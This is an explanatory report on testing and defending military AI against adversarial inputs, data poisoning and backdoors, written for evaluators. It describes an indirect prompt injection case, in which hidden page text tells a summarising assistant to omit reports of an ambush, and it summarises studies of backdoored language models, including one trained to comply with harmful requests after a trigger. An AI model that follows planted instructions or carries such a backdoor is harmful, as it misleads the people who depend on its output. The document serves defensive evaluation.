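A threat model that assumes no knowledge could be correct in the first week and wrong by the third month.

### How small changes can cause an error

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. As before, L is the model's error and A(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can turn x into. The attacker looks for

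x* = argmax L(x′), over all x′ in A(x),

which is the permitted version of the input with the largest error. In many laboratory studies, A(x) contains every picture in which no input value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

A linear model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a hypothetical model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of 0.01, adds up the results and labels the picture a tank if the total is above zero. Lowering every input by 0.1 lowers the score by

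1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0.

A tank that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and loses its label, although each input contributed only 0.001 to the change. If some weights are negative, the attacker raises the inputs with those weights instead, so the largest possible change in the score is ε · Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the weights.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect because most of them cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by about

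0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03.

That is roughly a thirtieth of the change the attacker achieved. A detector can therefore pass every sensor-noise test and still fail when an attacker makes coordinated changes of the same size.

Neural networks often respond approximately linearly to small changes in their inputs. An attacker with the weights can calculate how the error responds to each input. Other attackers have to estimate this from queries or a substitute model.

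In the field, the set of possible attacks, A(x), is different. An opponent cannot adjust individual pixels in the drone's camera, but it can cover a whole tank, even if a person would notice. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites earlier work on the same point, that real attackers may not limit themselves to the small changes many academics study. A test limited to small changes could miss the attack an opponent would find easiest.

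### Robust accuracy and adaptive testing

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly whichever permitted change the attacker makes. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a model f, it is

(1/n) × the number of inputs for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in A(xᵢ).

Testers can rarely try every x′. Suppose the drone's model labels 920 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and a red team finds changes that make it mislabel 500 of those. That leaves 420, so robust accuracy is at most 42 percent. It could be lower, because a better red team might succeed on more pictures.

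The limit is informative only if the red team adapts its attack to the defence. Suppose the contractor adds a filter T that smooths every picture before the model f processes it. A red team that reuses its old patterns is still attacking f(x′), while an opponent with a captured drone would attack f(T(x′)) by searching for patterns that survive the filter. In a hypothetical test, the old patterns might leave accuracy at 85 percent, which the contractor could truthfully report, even though the new ones reduce it to 20 percent.

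This problem was one reason DARPA launched a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). At the launch, DARPA (2019) noted that existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that scrambles each picture's pixels in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. Scrambling made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percent. They left open how well it would work against an attacker who learned about the defence and adapted to it.

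They also tested whether a force could keep spare models in reserve and replace one whose weights an opponent had stolen. Splitting the training data among three models made each weaker. When an opponent with no access used the same attack, each of the three was right on 10 to 12 percent of pictures, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data. The spares would therefore be a poor choice unless theft was likely.

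A failed attack can mean that the red team made a mistake. Testers can check for this by letting the team change the input without limit, in which case the attack should always succeed. A team with the model's weights should also do at least as well as one that can only query the model, and allowing larger changes should never reduce a team's success. If any of these checks fails, the red team should fix its attack before anyone concludes that the defence works.

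### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified bound is a proof that no change in A(x) can alter the model's answer for a given input. For the linear model above, the proof is that the attacker can move the score by at most 1.0, so any tank with a score above 1.0 keeps its label, however skilled the attacker is.

For a neural network, engineers can usually calculate only an overestimate of how far the score can move. If the true maximum is 1.0 but they can only prove that it is below 2.5, a tank with a score of 2 is safe, but they can't certify it. Certification therefore gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and a red team gives an upper limit. If engineers could certify 300 of the 1,000 pictures in the earlier example, robust accuracy would lie between 30 and 42 percent.

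Another method adds random noise to the input many times and uses the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the label cannot change as long as the attacker's total change is smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. With σ at 0.1 and p at 0.99, r is about 0.23. Moving 1,000 inputs by 0.1 each is a change of size 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, so the guarantee does not cover the attack on the linear model. If all 1,000 inputs move by the same amount, the guarantee covers moves of up to about 0.007 each.

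The guarantee applies only to particular inputs and a particular set of changes, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a tarpaulin over half of a tank. The guarantee is also only that the label stays the same, so a model that mistakes a tank for a car can have that wrong label certified.

### Results for images, radar and speech

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and tested attacks that assumed five levels of knowledge about it. In every case the attacker could digitally alter every pixel.

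| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Without an attack, the network was 73 percent accurate. An attacker with no access to the model lowered its accuracy to 18 percent, and one with full knowledge lowered it by only 10 points more. Zhang and colleagues considered either attack enough to disrupt operations. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose from 18 to 20 percent.

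They caution that CIFAR-10 images are very similar, which may have made a good substitute easy to train. An opponent without aerial images of its own tanks from the right angles could end up with a worse one. The network was also much simpler than current ones, so they recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

Knowledge of the model may not be the attacker's main advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested a speaker-identification model on Mandarin recordings, comparing carefully designed noise with crude changes to the sound.

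| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Designed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is unfair to the designed noise, which was made with a method for fooling transcription models rather than speaker-identification models. But it also shows that a red team can miss simple attacks if it tries only sophisticated ones. Another group's method, which needs only queries to a speaker-recognition model, succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of tests that played the sound through the air. Such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker. When Zhang and colleagues sent altered and unaltered recordings by radio, both arrived with too much static for the transcription model to work.

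Simulated reflectors on vehicles in radar images lowered a detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and identifies vehicles, from 57 to 32 percent. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56 percent. Retraining can thus remove a known weakness almost completely, at least when later attacks resemble those in the training images.

### Patterns on vehicles

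Zhang and colleagues tested printed patterns in the field by driving a Jeep through high desert and filming it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors. When they added the patterns to stored images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns also caused errors at low altitude, where a detector might box the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet the effect disappeared, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

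None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a pattern. So the experiment mainly measured whether the detectors could locate the vehicle. It is weaker evidence about whether an opponent could get a tank labelled as a car, as in the earlier example.

Altitude matters mainly because it determines how many pixels the pattern covers. Suppose the invented drone's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground as wide as the drone is high. A pattern one metre across covers 64 pixels from 30 metres, but only 16 from 120 metres. A lens with four times the zoom would bring it back to 64 pixels at 120 metres. A tester should therefore report the pattern's size in pixels as well as the altitude, or a commander might assume that a drone with a better camera is equally safe at the same altitude.

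Zhang and colleagues estimate that an opponent would need patterns at least as large as football fields to fool long-distance surveillance, which is too large for moving vehicles. They recommend running detectors on the same picture at several scales, because a pattern is unlikely to work at all of them. This advice is useful for high-flying aircraft, but a ground robot or an attack drone gets close enough to its target for a small pattern to fill much of the picture.

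Zhang and colleagues also argue that video makes a detector harder to fool. Even if a pattern fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which could be enough to track it. The calculation treats neighbouring frames as independent, but they are not, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

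A second type of sensor would make the attack harder, since a printed pattern does not fool radar. Zhang and colleagues warn against simply going with the majority of sensors, and cite the fatal collision of an Uber test car with a pedestrian in 2018, in which two of three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that limits on cost, weight and endurance make new protective measures hard to add as warfare gets cheaper.

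### Hidden instructions in text

A language model usually receives its user's instructions and the documents it has to process as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore give the model instructions by planting them in a document, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

Suppose an assistant summarises web pages and captured papers for the staff officer who is choosing a bridge. One page contains an instruction, invisible on the officer's screen, to leave out reports about the eastern bridge. If the assistant follows it, the officer gets a well-written summary that doesn't mention the ambush. An agent that can also send messages or change files could do more damage.

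The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the hidden instructions. Testers should also report how often the model succeeds at its real task, with and without the attack, because an assistant that ignored every document would have a perfect security score but be useless.

A low success rate offers little protection if the opponent can try many times. If each planted document has a 2 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

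1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

An adaptive opponent would do better than a fixed list of known attacks because it can learn from each failure. Testing a filter against such a list therefore has the same weakness as testing a detector against old paint patterns.

Text mostly avoids the physical obstacles that defeated the printed patterns. A copied sentence usually reaches the model letter for letter, regardless of distance, weather or camera angle. The opponent may also have plenty of chances to practise. If the assistant runs on a commercial model, anybody with an account can query that model, and if developers have published its weights, the opponent has white-box access from the start. The force's own instructions and filters may still be secret, but relying on that would be risky.

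The most dependable protection is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Conventional software can prevent an agent from sending messages outside the headquarters, even if hidden text contains instructions to do so. This restriction doesn't prevent the agent from writing a misleading summary, so the officer still needs the original reports.

### The case for and against assuming full knowledge

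Those who distrust secrecy argue that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Khlaaf and colleagues' doubts about the value of keeping weights secret support this view. MeriTalk reports that GARD's programme manager made a related argument from cryptography, that a field's technology improves when the field lets outsiders try to break it. The summary of DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target and hold up increasingly well against defences.

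The comparison with cryptography has limits, since a model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Designers can publish how a cryptographic system works because only a short key has to stay secret, and users can replace that key quickly. A model's weights are in every drone, and replacing them with a different model takes new training and testing.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They say opponents often have cheaper and more effective methods, such as ordinary static. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspect that researchers had selected the best examples. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly describes much academic work as removed from operational considerations. It says cyberattacks on the AI part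 of a system are often more practical, provided the attacker has access to the network. The National Academies committee calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

These arguments involve separate assumptions about what the attacker knows and what it can physically do. The printed patterns failed above 100 feet even though the attacker knew everything about the detectors. That result is a reason to limit A(x) to changes an opponent could make in the field, but not to assume that the opponent knows little about the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, knowing less about the model made the attack only 10 points less effective.

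A sensible main test would therefore give the red team the weights and restrict it to changes a real attacker could make, such as paint, covers and planted documents. This also saves time, because the team doesn't have to steal or rebuild the model. If the team finds no attack that works, a less informed opponent is unlikely to do better in the same conditions. If it does find one, the testers can repeat the attack with less knowledge of the model to learn how long secrecy would delay an attacker.

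Zhang and colleagues still advise protecting weights and training data, since an opponent must use more resources for each missing piece. Developers can keep this information secret and still test the system against an attacker who has all of it. But an evaluator shouldn't reject a system only because a fully informed attacker can defeat it. If each successful pattern takes three weeks to make, a detector may still be worth using in a raid tomorrow.

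### What DARPA's programmes add

GARD mainly produced tools for testing whether defences work. They include a testbed for repeatable evaluations called Armory, a library of attacks and defences, and a dataset for studying physical patterns. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can alter Armory's scenarios to check that a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported in March 2024 that the agency had transferred defensive capabilities from GARD to the CDAO. The tools make it easier to test whether a fielded model can withstand an adaptive attacker, but neither they nor the transfer establishes that any model can.

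There is still little field evidence. In late 2023, American, British and Australian teams in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to simulated attacks on their electronics, cameras and navigation. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called the red teaming rigorous, but the article gives no success rates.

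Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories where researchers control the data and can examine the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The summary of *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a newer DARPA programme, describes the attacks as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings and the risks to battlefield systems as largely unknown. The lack of battlefield demonstrations can support doubts about the threat, but few people have had the means to attempt one.

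SABER is meant to provide those means. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, plans two series of exercises, one with an autonomous ground vehicle and one with a drone. The red team may combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. The main measure for the vehicle is how far the attack reduces its average speed, and for the drone it is how often the mission fails.

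Bastian scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. A high R means a damaging, quick and cheap attack. The goal for the last of four experiments in each series is to raise R by 40 percent over the first.

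Including time and cost partly answers the complaint that academics ignore practicality, but a single score can hide what has changed. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 5 to 3 metres a second, so that P is 0.6, while T and C are both 0.5. With equal weights, R is about 1.9. If the team then cuts T to 0.2 and C to 0.3, R rises 45 percent to about 2.7, although the vehicle is no slower. An evaluator should therefore ask for P, T and C separately.

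Results may take some time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) named two of the participating companies in March, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May. Bastian's plan also keeps part of the work classified. The exercises won't settle the question of hidden instructions, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) excludes language models from them.

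### Attack or malfunction?

Zhang and colleagues are somewhat reassured that an attack works only once if the defenders discover it, because the defenders can then retrain the model against it. They compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when the side that noticed and replaced a defeated system sooner gained an advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice an attack depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

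Noticing an exploit can take far longer than any other stage. The earlier formula for exposure, d / (a + d), gave 20 percent for an opponent who needs 20 days and developers who need 5, assuming the developers notice the exploit at once. If they take 60 days to notice it, d becomes 65 and exposure rises to 76 percent. Attacks that hide objects are especially likely to cause such delays, because the crew sees only an empty road.

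Even after somebody notices the failures, the cause may be unclear. RAND Europe published *Adversarial artificial intelligence* for the British Foreign Office on 29 September 2026. The report examines five scenarios of attacks on military AI and finds that a deliberate attack can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction of a fragile model, which could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. A government might blame an enemy for a software fault, or dismiss an attack as a fault and leave the weakness open. The scenarios can show how such mistakes might happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often they would.

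A simple calculation shows how persistent the uncertainty can be. Suppose 5 percent of unexplained failures in the drone's detector come from attacks. A forensic check flags 80 percent of attacks and 10 percent of malfunctions. After a positive result, the probability of an attack is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent.

An ordinary malfunction is still more than twice as likely. The answer depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which nobody would know accurately at the start of a war.

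Crews may have recorded some attacks as malfunctions, which limits what an evaluator can learn from the absence of reported attacks. The argument for openness is also complicated by RAND's finding that even the perception that AI systems are vulnerable can weaken the credibility of British defence with allies and adversaries. A ministry may therefore want outside experts to attack its models but have good reason to keep the results secret.

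RAND recommends reviews after significant incidents, as well as recovery plans and fallback options. For the drone, a review would need the original video, the model version and the confidence scores so that testers could replay the failure. They could then photograph the same kind of vehicle with and without its unusual markings. If the detector finds the vehicle only when the markings are covered, the markings caused the failure, although a crew might have painted them for some reason other than to fool the detector.

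## What if the attacker can reach the data, the model or the software around it?

An opponent who can reach the training data, the model's files or the surrounding software can create a weakness in a drone's model, while one who paints a tank has to find a weakness the model already has. That access may come from a hacked network, a bribed employee or a public website where the contractor collects images.

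The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of attacks in 2025. For models that predict or classify, it distinguishes evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion changes the input, as the paint does. Poisoning changes the training data or the model itself, and privacy attacks extract information about them. For generative models, such as chatbots, the taxonomy also covers misuse. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same four classes for weapons testers. The classes describe what an attack does rather than where the attacker gets in, so an evaluator also has to check each point of access.

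### Training data

Some poisoning simply makes a model worse, and a test on held-out data may reveal that. A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose an opponent uploads pictures of tanks with an orange triangle on the turret, all labelled "car", to a public collection that the drone's contractor uses. The model still learns from the other images what a tank looks like, but it also learns that the triangle means "car". If f is the model the contractor would have trained on clean data, the backdoored model g is roughly

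g(x) = "car" if x contains the triangle, and f(x) otherwise.

If a share π of the test pictures contain the triangle, the accuracies of f and g can differ by at most π. When no test picture contains it, π is zero and the two models get the same score, however many pictures the tester uses. The 3 / n rule doesn't help either, because it relies on the same test pictures.

Guessing the trigger is also hopeless, because a five-by-five grid of black and white squares has 2²⁵ possible patterns, or about 34 million. A team that painted and photographed one pattern a minute would need about 64 years to try them all.

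The opponent may not need false labels. The National Academies committee notes that camouflage and deception can poison training data. If the contractor retrains the model on video from the front, the opponent could put orange triangles on civilian cars for months, so that the model learns from correctly labelled video to associate the triangles with civilian cars, and then put them on its tanks.

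An evaluator should ask for a list of all data sources, showing when the data were collected and who could add or relabel images. Someone independent of the supplier should check a sample of the labels. The test data need the same protection, because an attacker who can change them can remove the scenes where the model fails.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

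They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and also trained separate versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

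A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

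For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 percent, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The planted behaviour was to output gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little damage. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking malicious actions in a particular situation, would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

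In another experiment, they planted a more dangerous backdoor by fine-tuning an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which a force can guard much more easily than the public web.

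All of these were language models, so 250 is not an estimate for the drone's detector. The results do suggest that even when a contractor reports that 99.9 percent of the data are verified, an evaluator should ask whether an outsider could have placed a few hundred items in the rest.

### Purchased and open models

Most contractors adapt a large model that someone else has trained rather than train one from scratch. The Pentagon already offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular model may therefore reach many systems without attacking any of them directly.

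A buyer's normal checks may not reveal that a model has been poisoned. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes an attack on world models, which predict how a machine's surroundings will change. A controller uses these predictions to plan the machine's actions. On ordinary data, three of four poisoned models were within the normal range of seven clean ones on every measure. The fourth was a clear outlier, so these checks can still catch a clumsy attack.

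For each purchased model, an evaluator should ask who trained it, on what data, and exactly which file the contractor received. If the supplier won't answer, the evaluator can only inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor.

### What backdoor detectors achieve

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on such inspections in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running the model, which is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably causes a particular error. For the drone's detector, a computer would keep adjusting a small patch until the detector labelled most tanks as cars. A planted trigger is usually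 easier to find than a patch that fools a clean model, so quickly finding a small patch that works is a reason to suspect tampering.

Trigger inversion has worked well on object detectors, the type of model on the invented drone. One TrojAI team tested its scanner on 594 of them, 290 with backdoors. It classified 94 percent of the models correctly on average, compared with 61 percent for methods adapted from image classification. The scanner needed a few hundred seconds per model, whereas several older scanners took 50 hours on average. Results varied by task. The area under the ROC curve was as high as 0.96 for object detectors, but only 0.71 for a cybersecurity task involving network traffic.

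Clean models complicate the search because they can have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are misleading shortcuts learned from the training data, like the radar networks' reliance on the background. An attacker can exploit these without planting anything. A scanner that finds one gives a false alarm about sabotage, but the force still needs to fix the weakness.

BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It scored 0.98 on 125 models and won TrojAI's two rounds on language models. When *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) applied BAIT to models that write software, it wrongly flagged every clean model.

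Reese and colleagues found that detectors overfit to the models used to develop them and are very sensitive to training settings. For example, the detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A correction removed both false alarms, but another supplier's unusual settings might cause new ones.

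Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for models with published weights. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for possible triggers in them. It found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21 percent.

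The scanner also depends on fragments of the poisoned data appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 outputs sampled from one backdoored model had anything to do with the backdoor. Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a particular kind of task activated the poisoned behaviour instead, and a published trigger scanner flagged none of 18 such models. Samples from all 18 did contain biased text, which a person who knew what to look for might have noticed.

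If a supplier offers access to a model but not to its weights, testers can use only black-box methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed a model's outputs back to it, which exposed a trigger in 2.16 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every model, 137 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of exposing a trigger. But the method raised false alarms in 0.17 percent of attempts on clean models, so 137 attempts would wrongly flag about one clean model in five.

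A positive scan result is therefore a reason to investigate, and a negative one is weak evidence that a model is clean. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models in a small test, but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. An evaluator who receives a scan result should ask how often the scanner was right on models of the same type and size. This is unknown for many current models, because TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

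### What signatures and provenance records can show

A supplier can sign a model much as it would sign other software. It calculates a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is identical to the one the supplier signed.

Signing protects the model on its way to the force, but it can't show that the model was clean when it was signed. If the drone's contractor trained the detector on the pictures with orange triangles and then signed it, the backdoored model has a valid signature. So does an altered file signed by an insider with access to the key.

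A provenance record lists where the data and the model came from and who changed them. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommended checking provenance during data collection, ExecutiveGov reports. An accurate record can still describe poisoned data. For example, the entry "downloaded from this collection on 3 May" would be true even if an opponent had added poisoned pictures to the collection on 2 May. The record is most useful after somebody discovers the poisoning, because it shows which versions of the model used that collection.

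An evaluator can test the record by picking 50 training images at random and asking the contractor to trace each to its source. The evaluator can also start from the sources and check whether any of their images are missing from the training set. Neither check finds a backdoor, but a contractor who can't trace the images won't be able to remove those from a bad source later.

### Updates, configuration and the data pipeline

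An attacker who controls the update channel can change every drone at once. Signature checks block updates from unauthorised sources, but not an old version with a known weakness, because its signature is still valid. Testers should send the drone an unsigned update, an altered one and a genuine but outdated one, and check that it rejects all three. If operators need to return to an older version after a failure, the system needs a separate, authorised way to do so.

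Retraining on field data gives an opponent another way to attack the model, because those data include whatever the opponent chose to display. The National Academies committee recommends keeping training and test data on networks separate from those used for operations, but accepts that this makes rapid updates harder. That trade-off will be difficult for forces that want new versions within days. For each update, an evaluator should ask which field data went into it, who labelled them, and how the new version's results on a private test set differ from the previous version's.

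Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to touch the model. Suppose the drone reports a tank when its score is above 0.5, and an attacker raises that threshold to 0.99 in a configuration file. The drone now misses most tanks, although the model's hash is unchanged. An attacker could be just as effective by swapping the names "tank" and "car" in the list of labels, or by changing the program that resizes each picture before the model receives it.

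The signed package should therefore include the configuration and the data-processing software as well as the weights. Crews can also run a few stored pictures through the whole system before each flight and compare the results with the expected labels. This would reveal swapped labels and many other changes to the pipeline. It would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the pictures contained the trigger.

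### Stored weights and captured hardware

Changing stored weights and stealing them require different kinds of access. An attacker who can write to the storage can replace the whole model or alter part of the file, as Smith and colleagues describe. Checking the model's signature every time the drone loads it would detect either change, unless the attacker can also disable the check.

An attacker with read-only access can copy the weights without altering the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. The attacker can then use the copy to design white-box attacks and may be able to infer some of the training data. For a military model, those data could reveal which vehicles the force has good pictures of. An evaluator should ask who can read and who can write each copy of the weights, including backups and the contractor's copies, and check the access logs. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders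 can insert triggers or steal weights more easily than outsiders can.

An opponent who captures a drone has time to study it as well as access to its hardware. How far the damage spreads depends partly on which keys the drone stores. If every drone uses the same secret key to authenticate updates, capturing one may allow the opponent to send false updates to all the others. The opponent can't sign a false update with the drone's key if it stores only a public key for checking signatures.

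The most direct evidence would come from giving a red team a drone in the condition an opponent might recover it in, a fixed number of weeks and a specified set of equipment. The team should report what it extracted and how long that took. Encryption may only delay an opponent with a good laboratory, so evaluators should then ask how quickly the force can replace the exposed keys across the fleet.

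### Three assessments of one system

Smith and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories, propose one assessment that covers the infrastructure supporting the model, attacks on the model, and its performance once deployed, including in contested environments. This would be in addition to a full cyber assessment of the whole system. They want the testers to be independent of the developers, so that they can report weaknesses without fearing for their careers or working relationships.

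Each part covers problems that the others are likely to miss, as some examples for the invented drone illustrate:

| Problem | Would the infrastructure assessment reveal it? | Would the performance assessment? | Would attacks on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician's account can change the detection threshold | Yes | No | No |
| The training images contain no snow | No | Yes | Probably not |
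| A paint pattern makes the model label tanks as cars | No | No | Yes, if the red team finds the pattern |
| An orange triangle activates a backdoor | Only if the data store shows signs of tampering | No | Perhaps, with the weights and training data |

The three parts also need different materials. Smith and colleagues rate the training data as critical for assessing performance and attacks on the model, meaning testers can't assess either satisfactorily without it. They rate the deployed system as critical for assessing the infrastructure, and the training data as low priority. An evaluator who receives only a finished drone can therefore assess only the infrastructure properly. The final report should list what the team could not assess and the risk this leaves.

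They rate the operational environment as a low priority for assessing performance, although they want to know how the model performs in contested conditions. The large drops in performance when the scene changes in radar images suggest that this priority should be much higher.

### Why corrupt a model at all?

An attacker who can reach a force's networks could delete software, read plans or shut down communications, any of which may be easier than corrupting a model. The National Academies committee finds that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems.

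A corrupted model may go unnoticed for much longer than a deleted one. Suppose an opponent deletes the detector from 100 drones. The crews notice at once, and each loads a spare copy in ten minutes, so the force loses about 17 hours of drone time in total. If each drone flew four hours a day, a backdoor that nobody discovered for 60 days would affect 24,000 flight hours. It would hide only the tanks with an orange triangle, but the opponent could wait until the night before an offensive to paint the triangles.

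Waiting is risky for the attacker too. The poisoning may have failed, as it did with 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, or later training may have weakened it. The attacker can't easily check this without a copy of the current model, and using the trigger may expose it.

The objection is strongest for configuration files and stored weights, because an attacker who can change those has usually broken into the system already. It is much weaker for public training data and open models, which an opponent can poison without entering a military network, so cyber defences around the drone would not prevent it.

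### Finding a clean version

After a poisoning attack, loading an older model is quick but may leave the backdoor in place. Suppose the drone's contractor added the poisoned pictures before training version 5, and the force now uses version 12. Going back to version 11 takes ten minutes and doesn't remove the backdoor. Version 4 doesn't have the backdoor, but it was trained without any pictures of snow. If the backdoor came from a purchased model that the contractor used to build all twelve versions, no older version is safe.

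An evaluator should therefore ask which stored version predates each outside source of data or models. If none does, the contractor has to retrain without the suspect source. To do that, the contractor must still have the other data, know which items to exclude, and have the computers and staff for the work. Retraining from the same purchased model could bring the problem back.

Removing a backdoor from an existing model is less certain. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove one completely without harming the model's normal performance. One method in their report reduced the success rate of triggers in text models from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. The invented drone already misses 8 percent of vehicles, so a remaining rate of that size would hardly matter. A second trigger that the method never found would be a greater worry.

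Knowing whether a restored version is clean is harder than restoring it. Suppose that after a break-in, the evaluator sees an even chance that the backup has a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88 percent of backdoored models and never flags a clean one finds nothing. The chance that the backup has a backdoor is then

(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5) ≈ 11 percent.

A second scanner would reduce this to between 1 and 2 percent if the two scanners' errors were independent. They probably aren't, because many scanners look for similar kinds of trigger. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different research teams worked better than combining those from a single team, so an evaluator should prefer scanners that use different methods.

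If investigators know when the attacker got in, a hash recorded before that date and stored elsewhere can be better evidence than a scan. If the backup still matches the hash, nobody has altered it since the hash was recorded. A match doesn't rule out earlier poisoning, so the evaluator also needs the provenance record.

A programme can rehearse this recovery by having a trusted team plant a backdoor in a copy of the system. The programme's staff learn only that marked vehicles are disappearing from the map. They have to find the source, choose or build a clean version, return it to the crews and justify their belief that it is clean. The trusted team knows the trigger, so it can then check whether the restored model still responds to it. After a real attack, the programme may have to decide whether a model is clean without knowing the trigger.

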